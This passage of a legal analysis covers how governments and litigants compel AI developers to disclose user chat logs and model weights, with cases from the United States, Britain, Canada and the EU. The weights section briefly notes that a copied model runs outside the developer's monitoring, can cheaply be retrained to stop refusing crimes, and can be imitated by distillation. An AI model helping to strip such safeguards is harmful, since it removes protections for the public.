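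If the group is reversed, Heron Ireland is the parent, with its executives and main offices in Dublin. Heron Inc. becomes its American subsidiary, with a sales team and some engineers in San Francisco, and Heron Ireland also owns Heron Singapore. The American court still has general jurisdiction over Heron Inc., but Heron Inc. cannot replace its parent's directors or give them orders. Courts less often find that a subsidiary controls its parent's data, according to Inside Privacy, and they look at whether the subsidiary has access to it in the ordinary course of business.

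Whether Heron Inc. would have to produce logs held in Dublin therefore depends on how the group works. If its engineers open European users' logs every week to investigate faults, a court applying the practical-ability test would probably order Heron Inc. to produce them. A court applying the legal-right test would ask whether the engineers had access only by permission that the Dublin company could withdraw at any time, or whether a contract entitled Heron Inc. to the logs.

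The American and Singaporean subsidiaries are sister companies, meaning they have the same parent but neither owns the other. Ordering one to produce the other's data raises much the same problem as *Citric Acid*, except that here a common parent could tell both what to do. Prosecutors could avoid the problem in the original group by serving that parent in San Francisco, but in the reversed group the parent is in Dublin, so the contracts and logins between the sisters matter much more.

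| Company served in the United States | Who holds the logs | How the companies are connected | "Legal right" | "Practical ability" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US parent | Irish subsidiary | Parent owns all the shares | Control | Control |
| US subsidiary | Irish parent | US staff can open the logs but have no right to them | Probably no control | Probably control |
| US subsidiary | Irish parent | No right to the logs and no access | No control | No control |
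| US subsidiary | Singapore sister | Contract entitles the US company to copies | Control | Probably control |
| US subsidiary | Singapore sister | US staff run the servers remotely but have no right to the logs | Probably no control | Probably control |

Prosecutors could also try to serve the Irish parent directly. They would no longer need to show that Heron Inc. controlled the logs, but they would have to defend the court's power over Heron Ireland. The parent's own American sales or its part in an alleged crime might support specific jurisdiction. An appeals court relied on the second ground in 1983 when it upheld a subpoena to the Swiss trader Marc Rich.

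### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

For a while, it was uncertain whether American prosecutors could get customer data stored abroad, even from a company that plainly controlled it. In December 2013, a judge in New York issued a warrant to Microsoft for the emails of a suspect in a drugs investigation. Microsoft handed over what it stored in the United States but refused to produce emails on a server in Dublin. Nobody disputed that Microsoft controlled those emails, because its American staff could retrieve them from the United States. The parties disagreed about whether the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 statute under which the judge had issued the warrant, applied to data abroad.

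The government argued that the warrant worked like a subpoena, because no officers would search anything in Ireland and Microsoft would hand over the emails in the United States. Courts had long ordered banks and traders to produce records from abroad on this basis. Microsoft answered that those were the companies' own business records, whereas emails belonged to the customer. It compared the emails to papers that a customer had locked in a safe deposit box at a bank's overseas branch. On this view, a court might order the bank to produce its own account records from that branch, but could not make it open the box.

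The trial court sided with the government. In 2016, an appeals court, the Second Circuit, reversed that decision, mainly because the statute used the word "warrant". Warrants traditionally apply only within the United States, and nothing in the statute suggested that Congress meant this one to apply abroad. Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result but doubted that a provider's choice of server should decide the matter, and he urged Congress to modernise the law. Microsoft chose where to store emails largely by the country a user entered at sign-up, which it did not check, so an American suspect could put emails beyond the reach of a warrant by claiming to live in Ireland.

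The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. In March, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers of communication and computing services to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" whether or not it is in the United States. In April, the Court dismissed the case as moot. Hemmings and colleagues conclude that the Act mainly confirmed what courts had already been doing. This is right about business records, but the Act restored the power to get customers' emails from abroad, which the Second Circuit had taken away.

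The Act also applies to foreign providers under US jurisdiction, but it does not extend that jurisdiction or define control. Storing logs in Dublin is therefore no defence for Heron Inc. in either version of the group. In the reversed version, however, it can still argue that the logs belong to its parent and are outside its own control.

A developer in San Francisco cannot count on the Ninth Circuit's narrower definition, because prosecutors may apply for a warrant under the 1986 statute in any federal trial court with jurisdiction over the crime. Microsoft has its headquarters in Washington State, which is also in the Ninth Circuit, but the warrant it received came from New York.

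### Orders to foreign parents in Britain and Canada

British and Canadian courts have both ruled on whether investigators can demand documents directly from a foreign parent that has a local subsidiary. The British case concerned KBR, an American engineering group. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates major fraud and bribery, had already demanded documents from KBR's British subsidiary. When officers of the American parent, KBR, Inc., came to London for a meeting in July 2017, an SFO investigator handed one of them a notice demanding documents held in the United States. The High Court upheld the notice because the parent had a "sufficient connection" to Britain; for example, its compliance staff had to approve some of the payments that the SFO was investigating.

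The UK Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in *KBR v. SFO* (2021). English courts presume that Parliament does not intend a law to govern foreigners' conduct abroad unless the law's wording or purpose shows otherwise, and the Supreme Court found no such intention in the SFO's statute. KBR, Inc. had no place of business in Britain, and Parliament had provided for mutual legal assistance, with safeguards that a direct notice would bypass. The Court also found no basis in the statute for the High Court's "sufficient connection" test.

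Under this ruling, the SFO could not use a British subsidiary of Heron to impose a notice on Heron Inc. The ruling concerns only one statute and does not protect a British company that keeps its own documents abroad. British courts can order people abroad to produce electronic data under the Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019, but only where a treaty provides for it. Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* mentions this Act among comparable foreign powers.

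An Ontario judge reached the opposite conclusion in a case about OVH, a French cloud company. In April 2024, during a national security investigation, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police obtained a production order for information about the accounts behind four IP addresses, but not the content of any messages. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The order named both the French parent and its Canadian subsidiary, which runs data centres in Canada but said it could not access the group's global customer records.

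In September 2025, the judge upheld the order against both companies (privacylawyer.ca, *What digital sovereignty?*, 2025). The parent had no office in Canada, but the judge found that it had a "virtual presence" there. OVH operated data centres in Canada, and its website presented the group as a single global business. The judge also found that the subsidiary had possession or control of the records, partly because it had previously provided police with data about an address hosted in Germany.

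The "virtual presence" test came from *Brecknell*, a 2018 case in which British Columbia's Court of Appeal allowed an order against Craigslist, the American classified advertising site. A Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands argues on Privacylawyer.ca that *Brecknell* was wrong and did not fit OVH anyway. Craigslist had told the police that it would comply with an order, whereas OVH's parent rejected Canadian jurisdiction from the start. The lawyer also objects that the subsidiary had only passed on to the police data that its parent chose to release, and that this doesn't prove control.

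The objection about control is strong if control requires a legal right, because a company that asks its parent for a favour cannot insist on it. The objection is weaker under a practical-ability test, because a record of successful requests is evidence that the next one would succeed. The author warns that subsidiaries may now refuse all help to avoid creating such evidence. The judge's finding against the parent did not depend on this point, since the order named the parent directly.

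OVH asked the Ontario Superior Court to review the ruling, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) announced that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice, and that both intend to contest the charges. The group has two data centres in Canada, so it has property there that a court could use to collect a fine.

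Belgian courts have taken a similar approach to Canada's, making Yahoo! and Skype produce data stored outside Belgium, as Hemmings and colleagues note. In a separate Canadian civil case about news publishers' content, an Ontario court found that it had jurisdiction over OpenAI because the company had a "real and substantial connection" to the province, according to National Law Review. That ruling concerned the court's power to hear a lawsuit, but similar facts, such as local users and revenue, could support a claim that a developer is virtually present.

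### When foreign law forbids compliance

OVH also argued that French law prohibited its parent from complying. France's 1968 blocking statute forbids anyone to supply economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings, except as treaties or other laws allow. The penalty is up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company. French officials told the Canadian court that the statute applied and offered to speed up a request for mutual legal assistance. The judge accepted that the statute applied but saw no "real risk" of prosecution, because France had rarely enforced it. In the best-known conviction, a French lawyer paid a €10,000 fine in 2007.

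The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Aérospatiale* (1987). After a small plane crashed in Iowa, the injured people sued its French manufacturers, which said that the blocking statute prevented them from producing documents directly. The court held that the statute did not take away an American judge's power to order production, and that the plaintiffs did not have to use the treaty procedure first. A judge should instead consider comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' laws and interests, by weighing five factors:

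- how important the information is to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how much refusal would harm important American interests, and how much compliance would harm those of the country where the information is.

Judges often also consider how severely the foreign country would punish the company for complying, and whether the company has acted in good faith. If nobody enforces a blocking statute, judges have less reason to expect severe punishment. French prosecutors could strengthen OVH's position abroad by enforcing France's statute more often, but they would be prosecuting French companies.

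In the 1980s, a grand jury investigating drug trafficking served a subpoena on the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records held at its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank replied that foreign secrecy laws prohibited disclosure. The trial court fined it $25,000 a day until it complied, a total of $1,825,000, and an appeals court upheld the fine in 1984. The judges gave great weight to the American interest in tracing drug money, and thought a formal request to the foreign courts would delay the grand jury too much.

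Companies occasionally win. Hemmings and colleagues describe a 1987 case in which the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let a bank be punished for withholding records, partly because nobody had accused the bank of wrongdoing and it had tried in good faith to comply. The Justice Department also restrains its own prosecutors, who must get written approval from its Office of International Affairs before issuing a subpoena like the one served on the Bank of Nova Scotia. The office considers how badly the prosecutors need the records and whether a treaty request would work instead.

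EU data protection law could put Heron Ireland in a stronger position than the French statute would. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order for personal data is recognised only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A company that breaks the rules on transfers risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, which for a large developer is a much more credible threat than the French statute's €90,000. However, the European Commission told the US Supreme Court in the Microsoft case that the GDPR also allows some transfers without such an agreement, including those necessary for important reasons of public interest. An American judge could use those exceptions to find no real conflict between the order and EU law.

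The CLOUD Act added a formal way to challenge an order because of foreign law, but few companies can use it. A provider has 14 days to file a motion to quash, asking the court to cancel the order. It must reasonably believe that the customer lives outside the United States and is not a "US person", which includes citizens and permanent residents. It must also show a material risk that disclosure would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to make one. The judge can cancel or change the order only after finding that disclosure would break that law and that the interests of justice favour the provider.

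Suppose prosecutors order Heron Inc. to produce the chats of a British citizen in London, and British law forbids disclosure. Heron Inc. can use the new procedure to challenge the order. It could not if the user were an American student living in London, or if the only conflicting law were that of a country without an agreement. In those cases it would have to rely on the older comity factors. Inside Privacy described challenges based on them as uncommon and rarely successful.

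## Compelled disclosure of user logs

Once a government has identified the right company to serve, the legal process it must use depends on the kind of record it wants. Chatbot logs consist of content (prompts, uploaded files and answers) and account records, such as the user's name, email address, payment details, session times and IP addresses. The content can be more revealing than a list of web searches, because people explain their problems to a chatbot in full sentences and may return to the same conversation for months.

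A developer cannot disclose logs it has already deleted. OpenAI keeps a consumer's chats until the user deletes them, then erases them within 30 days unless it has legal or security reasons to keep them, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It normally keeps data that businesses send through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, for 30 days. ChatGPT Enterprise customers set their own retention periods, and some API customers have agreements under which OpenAI stores nothing. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they allowed it to use the chats for training, and for 30 days if they did not. In 2025, Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, but it kept chats that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

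Under the Stored Communications Act, American investigators can send a provider a letter, without a judge's approval, requiring it to preserve existing records for 90 days while they apply for a warrant. A second request extends the period by another 90 days.

### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots

The Stored Communications Act bars the providers it covers from disclosing the contents of communications, with some exceptions, and specifies how the government can compel disclosure. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Appleton, 2026) describes the two categories of provider the Act covers. An electronic communication service, such as email, lets users send or receive electronic communications. A remote computing service, such as cloud storage, offers the public computer storage or processing over a network. Congress wrote both definitions in 1986, and neither mentions anything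 like a chatbot.

The case for coverage starts with the broad meaning of "electronic communication". *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) argues from the Act's legislative history that a prompt counts as the contents of a communication even though no second person receives it. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) notes that for over 20 years courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website's server as electronic communications. Some courts have also treated search queries as contents. Lawyers on a panel reported in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots probably fall into both categories.

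The website cases show that a prompt is an electronic communication, but a company isn't a communication service merely because people send it messages. In 2005 a federal judge in New York held that the airline JetBlue was not one, although passengers sent it information through its website. A chatbot developer could make the same argument about prompts that go only to its own model.

The second category fits better, because the model processes text for the public. But the Act (*U.S. Code, Title 18, § 2702*) protects contents in this category only if the provider holds them "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and has no authority to access them for other services. A developer that trains models on its users' chats arguably has that authority. A California appeals court used similar reasoning against Snap and Meta in July 2024. *Privacy Protections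 of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) severely criticised the decision, which the state's supreme court agreed to review. On this argument, a business whose contract forbids training on its chats has a stronger claim to protection than a consumer who has agreed to such training.

Exclusion from the Act would mostly hurt users. The developer could share their chats with anyone unless its contracts or other laws forbade it, and prosecutors could try to get them with a subpoena. Prosecutors seem to assume the Act applies, since a federal agent cited it when applying for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025. Pfefferkorn considers this close to a concession by the government, but admits the agent may simply have copied the wording from an email warrant.

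If the Act does apply, the government needs the following:

| Record | Usual legal process | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, session times, IP addresses | Subpoena, without a judge's prior approval | Relevance to an investigation |
| Other account records, such as which features the user opened | Court order | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant and material |
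| Prompts, uploaded files and answers | Warrant | Probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime |

The last row simplifies the statute. Pell and Salgado point out that, on some readings, it requires no warrant for content that the user has already opened or that is more than 180 days old. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, requires a warrant for emails regardless of the statute. Best Lawyers argues that prompts deserve the same protection because users write them and entrust them to a provider, as they do with emails. OpenAI's policy is to demand a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing content. Pfefferkorn finds xAI's policy more ambiguous because it also mentions subpoenas.

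The government's main constitutional counterargument is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal decision on whether the doctrine covers chat histories. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search when they obtained about two hours of a man's location records from Google. He had agreed to let Google collect the data, but the majority did not treat this as giving up his constitutional protection. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information.

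*Warshak* and *Chatrie* probably do not help foreign users abroad, because the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect them. The Act can protect them. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that it covered emails that Microsoft stored in the United States for an Indian citizen imprisoned in Australia. Whether the Act covers chatbots, and what it requires for old chats, therefore matters more to foreign users than to Americans, who can also rely on the Constitution.

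### Criminal cases and the published counts

In 2025, Forbes found what it called the first known federal warrant for OpenAI's user data, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. Department of Homeland Security investigators wanted to identify the administrator of a child abuse website, whom they knew only by a username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about harmless exchanges with ChatGPT, including a prompt asking what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The warrant described the user by that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's answers, and ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's name, credentials, session histories and IP addresses for April 2025.

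Lawyers call this a reverse warrant, because investigators start with something a person did and ask the company who did it. The investigators wanted only one account, but the same kind of search could presumably find every account that entered a certain phrase. OpenAI's policy says that a request must "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns, and Stanford CIS (2025) asked how the company would apply this to a warrant that matches many users. Reverse warrants for location data once made up over a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States, according to Pfefferkorn. Google then moved the data onto users' phones, where a warrant served on the company could not reach it.

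Investigators have also sought the chatbot logs of people they already suspected. The FBI used a warrant to get a stalking suspect's prompts from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In a New York prosecution, a defendant named Kim asked Judge Schofield to quash a government warrant to OpenAI, arguing that it was too broad and would expose communications with a lawyer. Inner City Press (2026) reported that the judge told OpenAI not to respond while the motion was pending. According to Best Lawyers, the judge later refused to quash the warrant.

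Police can also obtain conversations from a user's home or phone, in which case it makes no difference where the developer is incorporated. FBI agents searching a defendant's home found 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude, and the court ruled in February 2026 that legal privilege did not protect them, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Rules That a Defendant's Communications With Generative AI Are Not* (2026). In another case, a vandalism suspect gave police the passcode to a phone containing incriminating ChatGPT conversations.

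AI developers have received few government demands for user data compared with older technology companies. OpenAI reported 71 requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts in response, while Google reports more than 200,000 requests in six months. OpenAI's count is a poor estimate of current demand because it predates the warrants described above and over a billion people a week now use its models. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how much the company disclosed, since a single account may contain years of conversations.

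### The order for 20 million conversations

A copyright lawsuit has led to a far larger disclosure than any known criminal investigation. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and a federal court in New York later combined the case with similar ones. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how it used their work. They learned that OpenAI was deleting some of them and raised this in January 2025 (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

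The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users and most API customers, including chats that users had deleted. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for universities, or customers whose data OpenAI never stored. OpenAI's duty to keep this data ended on 26 September 2025. The company then said that it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, which implies that it had been keeping them until then. Although an Irish company had been responsible for European users' data since 2024, an American judge's order still delayed the deletion of their chats.

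OpenAI continued to hold data saved between April and September 2025. It also had to keep data on accounts the Times had flagged (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*).

The 20 million conversations came from a different set. They were randomly selected from the tens of billions of logs OpenAI had from its normal business, and dated from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI says that the Times first wanted 1.4 billion conversations. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, which the plaintiffs accepted. In October OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs' works.

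Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) summarises Stein's reasons. He found that conversations that did not reproduce any articles were still relevant, because OpenAI might use them to argue fair use, and that no legal precedent or rule required Wang to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure. OpenAI also relied on a case about secret wiretaps, but Stein found that case different because ChatGPT's users had given their data to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI had lawfully kept it.

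Both judges thought three safeguards together protected users well enough: the small sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the plaintiffs could use the material. OpenAI ran the chats through a tool designed to remove or mask personal information, and limited the plaintiffs' ability to copy or print irrelevant conversations. Such a tool can remove names and phone numbers fairly reliably, but it is harder to mask details that identify someone only in combination, such as an unusual occupation, a small town and a recent divorce. The restrictions on use therefore probably matter as much as the masking.

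The order may conflict with the Stored Communications Act. If the Act covers ChatGPT, it generally forbids OpenAI from giving the contents of chats to private litigants, even with names removed. Stein's reasons, as summarised, concern relevance and privacy, not this restriction. One possible answer is that OpenAI is the intended recipient of a prompt and can therefore consent to its disclosure under the Act. But that argument would also let a developer disclose its users' prompts to almost anyone, so it would be uncomfortable for a company that promises privacy to make.

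Courts do not always give civil litigants access to user logs. In June 2026 a judge blocked a lender's subpoena to OpenAI for a former executive's ChatGPT records, treating them as protected legal work, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*. OpenAI was not a party to that dispute, whereas it is the defendant in the copyright litigation, where the logs may prove its own conduct.

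OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied with Stein's ruling. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected works, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied violating the preservation order. Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that the sanctions could stop OpenAI from using the 20 million chats in its defence. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that as of 2 November the court had not ruled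 on the main question, whether training on the articles was fair use.

### Surveillance under section 702

American intelligence agencies can get foreigners' chats without a warrant for each person. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, works in three steps:

1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the kinds of foreign intelligence they want, with rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' data. A special court reviews the certification, normally once a year, but does not approve individual targets.
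2. Analysts choose the targets, who must be foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be outside the United States. There were about 290,000 targets in 2024.
3. The government sends a directive to a provider, which must secretly help collect the targets' communications. The provider can challenge the directive before the same court.

*The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) explains that the Act's two categories also help define who can receive a directive. In 2024 Congress widened that definition to include many other companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. A developer outside both categories might therefore still receive a directive, as might the company that rents servers to it. No directive to an AI developer is publicly known, but the secrecy rules would keep one from becoming public.

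The authority lapsed in June 2026 while Congress was disputing its renewal, but providers must still obey directives issued under certifications the court had already approved, until those certifications expire in 2027. Foreign users therefore had much the same exposure in July 2026, when Chavez described the position, as before the lapse. If Congress does not renew the authority before the certifications expire, agencies will generally need a court order for each target whose communications they want to collect from a provider in the United States.

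### A German prosecutor's request

Foreign governments also want logs from American developers. Suppose a prosecutor in Frankfurt is investigating a local man for fraud and believes he used Heron's chatbot to write letters to his victims. Suppose too that Heron Inc., the American parent, stores European users' logs in Virginia rather than with Heron Ireland in Dublin.

The prosecutor can write to Heron Inc. and ask for the logs. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider voluntarily give a foreign government the name and IP addresses on an account, but generally forbids handing over the chats.

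The traditional way to get the chats is mutual legal assistance. The German justice authorities send the request to the US Justice Department, whose lawyers check it. An American prosecutor then asks a federal judge for a warrant, which requires probable cause even if German law would accept less. Heron Inc. gives the chats to American officials, who send them to Germany. Appleton describes the equivalent process for American requests to Canada and defends it because the compulsory order comes from a court in the country where the evidence is held. The process is slow, and in 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The German prosecutor should therefore ask for the logs to be preserved before the suspect deletes them.

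The CLOUD Act allows the United States to make agreements that lift its ban on companies giving content to foreign governments. Its agreement with Britain has been in force since October 2022, and its agreement with Australia since January 2024. A British judge can therefore order disclosure of the chats, and the British authorities can send the order directly to Heron Inc. The case must involve serious crime, and the order cannot target Americans or people in the United States. The obligation to comply comes from British law, since the agreement only lifts the American ban.

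British authorities made 20,142 requests to American providers in the first two years of their agreement, almost all for live interception, while American authorities made 63 requests to British ones. The Frankfurt prosecutor cannot use this route, because Germany has no such agreement. The EU and the United States began negotiating one in 2019, and Canada has been negotiating its own since 2022. Appleton opposes the Canadian agreement, arguing that Canada would give up judicial control without limiting the United States' existing power to order its providers to produce data from Canada.

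Since 18 August 2026 the prosecutor has had a faster option under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which lets authorities in one member state send a production order directly to a provider's representative or designated office in another. Providers that offer covered services in the EU must name a representative or office there, even if they have no other presence in the EU. Heron would presumably name Heron Ireland, which would have ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. A provider that refuses without a valid reason could be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

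The prosecutor can order disclosure of the suspect's subscriber details without a judge's approval, but needs that approval for the chats. For the chats, the offence must also normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, and fraud in Germany carries a maximum of five. When ordering content such as chats, the issuing authority must usually notify the country where it sends the order, and that country can object. It does not have to notify Ireland here, because the suspect lives in Germany and apparently committed the crime there.

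Heron might still argue that the Regulation doesn't cover its chatbot. The Regulation applies to communication services, and also to online services that store or process data for their users, but the latter are covered only if storage is a "defining component" of the service. A chatbot that saves every conversation and draws on old ones to answer new questions seems to qualify, while one that deletes each conversation when the user closes the window probably does not.

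The Regulation applies wherever the provider keeps the data, so storing the chats in Virginia is not a defence by itself. But Heron Ireland would have to get the chats from Heron Inc., and the Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots, forbids Heron Inc. to disclose them to a foreign government. Heron could object on this ground. If the German authorities wanted to maintain the order, a German court would weigh the two countries' interests and the company's connections with each. Moving the chats to Dublin, under Heron Ireland's control, would make the German order much easier to carry out.

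The prosecutor cannot ask a court for a directive under Section 702. American agencies could choose to pass on a tip from their own surveillance, but German courts would have to decide whether to allow it as evidence.

### Article 48 and American orders for European logs

If the logs are in Dublin and an American prosecutor wants the same chats, Article 48 of the GDPR makes the American order unenforceable in the EU unless it is based on an international agreement. The company may still use the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board said that a company relying on those grounds needs both a lawful reason to disclose the data and a lawful basis for transferring it out of the EU. A foreign order does not automatically provide either.

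If Heron Inc. controls the logs under American law, though, the American prosecutor does not need an Irish court to enforce the demand. Article 48 might then make compliance unlawful for Heron Ireland, but Heron Inc. could only raise that as a comity argument.

Article 48 is even weaker if Heron Ireland has already sent the logs to Virginia for ordinary business reasons. Heron Inc. then has its own copy in the United States and can comply with an American warrant without asking anyone in Dublin for a transfer. Companies can make such business transfers under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which relies on an American executive order that limits surveillance and creates a court to review complaints. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in 2025, and an appeal was pending in July 2026, according to Chavez.

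European law allows cross-border orders more readily when European authorities issue them. The e-Evidence Regulation lets a German judge order the production of chats stored in Virginia, much as the CLOUD Act lets an American judge order the production of chats stored in Dublin. If both judges ordered Heron Ireland to produce the chats in Dublin, it could be fined up to 2% of worldwide turnover for refusing the German order and up to 4% for unlawfully complying with the American one.

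## Compelled disclosure of model weights

Much of the law on disclosing chats exists to protect the users who typed them. Users have little privacy interest in model weights, which are the developer's own product, so a developer resisting an order to disclose its weights has to rely mainly on its own rights.

A copy of the weights also includes all of the model's capabilities. Unlike an order for one suspect's chats, an order for the weights covers everything the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars training the model to do. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever runs the copy can do so without the developer's monitoring, and can usually train it to stop refusing to help with crimes for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

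A developer cannot take back weights it has disclosed. A court can order the recipient to delete its copy, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists. Leaked chats can't be taken back either, but anyone who obtains leaked weights could use the model to write malware. The commercial damage fades because developers replace their best models every few months.

### Four degrees of disclosure

Because a copy is so risky, it matters how much a demand for "disclosure" or "access" actually requires. There are four degrees, from the most intrusive to the least:

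- **Copy:** the developer hands over the file, and the recipient can run it, change it or pass it on.
- **Controlled inspection:** reviewers examine the weights or the code on the developer's computer, usually in a locked room without an internet connection, and leave without a copy.
- **Testing access:** officials or experts send prompts to the model and study the answers, while the weights stay where they are. They may also get a version without the usual safety filters.
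- **Written description:** the developer reports facts about the model, such as its size, training data, test results, and where it keeps the weights and how it guards them.

A reviewer would learn almost nothing from reading model weights in a locked room, because the weights are a very long list of numbers. To inspect them usefully, the reviewer has to run programs on them, so the room needs powerful computers or a connection to some. Letting a recipient test the model is also risky, because a recipient who collects enough of its answers can use them to train an imitation, a technique called distillation.

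### American civil lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The federal rules let a party ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" files. Such requests cover all the degrees of disclosure above except a written description, which a party gets by sending written questions. The judge decides how far a request may go by weighing the importance of the evidence against the burden of producing it, and can order that a trade secret be disclosed only in a specified way.

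Suppose a novelist sues Heron Inc., the invented developer in San Francisco, claiming that its model memorised her books. She could first ask in writing which of her books Heron used for training. Her expert could then test a version of the model without the filter that blocks long quotations. If that was not enough, the expert could visit Heron's office and measure how strongly the model predicts each next word of her novels, which requires access to more than its ordinary answers. To get a copy of the weights, she would have to explain why these steps were not sufficient, and it is hard to see why they would not be.

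Judges have long dealt with a similar problem when ordering the disclosure of software source code. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model order under which the opposing party's experts read the code on a computer with no network connection, in a secured room, and can request only limited printouts. Authors suing OpenAI inspected its training data on similar terms in 2024, at the company's San Francisco office. In the New York Times case, OpenAI instead let the newspaper's experts search the data on virtual machines that it controlled, and its engineers accidentally erased some of the experts' work. Controlled inspection protects the owner's secret but leaves the party under investigation in control of the evidence.

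A judge may treat a company's logs differently from its technology, as one did in 2008. Viacom, a media company, was suing YouTube and its owner, Google, for copyright infringement, and wanted the source code of their search engine because it suspected that the code favoured infringing videos. The judge refused, finding that mere suspicion did not justify putting such a valuable secret at risk, but ordered YouTube to hand over its records of which videos each user had watched. No published American decision seems to have ordered a frontier developer to give a litigant the weights of an unreleased model, and the Viacom ruling suggests why a litigant would struggle to get such an order.

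### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute, gives the US government much stronger powers than an ordinary litigant has. It lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Title VII lets the government gather information by requiring reports, inspecting records and property, and taking sworn testimony. Title I lets it require a company to accept its contracts and fill its orders first, and lets it allocate materials, services and facilities.

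President Biden used Title VII for AI in 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report their training plans, their safety test results, who possessed the model weights, and what measures protected them. The order did not require developers to hand over the weights themselves. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In February 2026, the Trump administration threatened to go further in a dispute over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. The contract prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted terms that allowed any lawful use, and he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that US officials threatened to invoke the DPA and use the software without the company's agreement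 unless it gave in by that Friday. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped this threat by Friday and chosen the "supply chain risk" label and a government-wide ban instead.

No court therefore ruled on what the Act allows. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the threat probably relied on Title I and that its legality depended on what the Pentagon wanted:

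- If it wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, the government could say that it was only changing the terms of sale for an existing product. Anthropic could answer that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.
- If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training, the result would look much more like a new product. The Act does not clearly let the government demand one, and the Supreme Court has been sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws.

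Anthropic could have met either demand without disclosing any weights, because the Pentagon would have used Claude as a customer does. This would have disclosed no more than testing access does, although the purpose is different.

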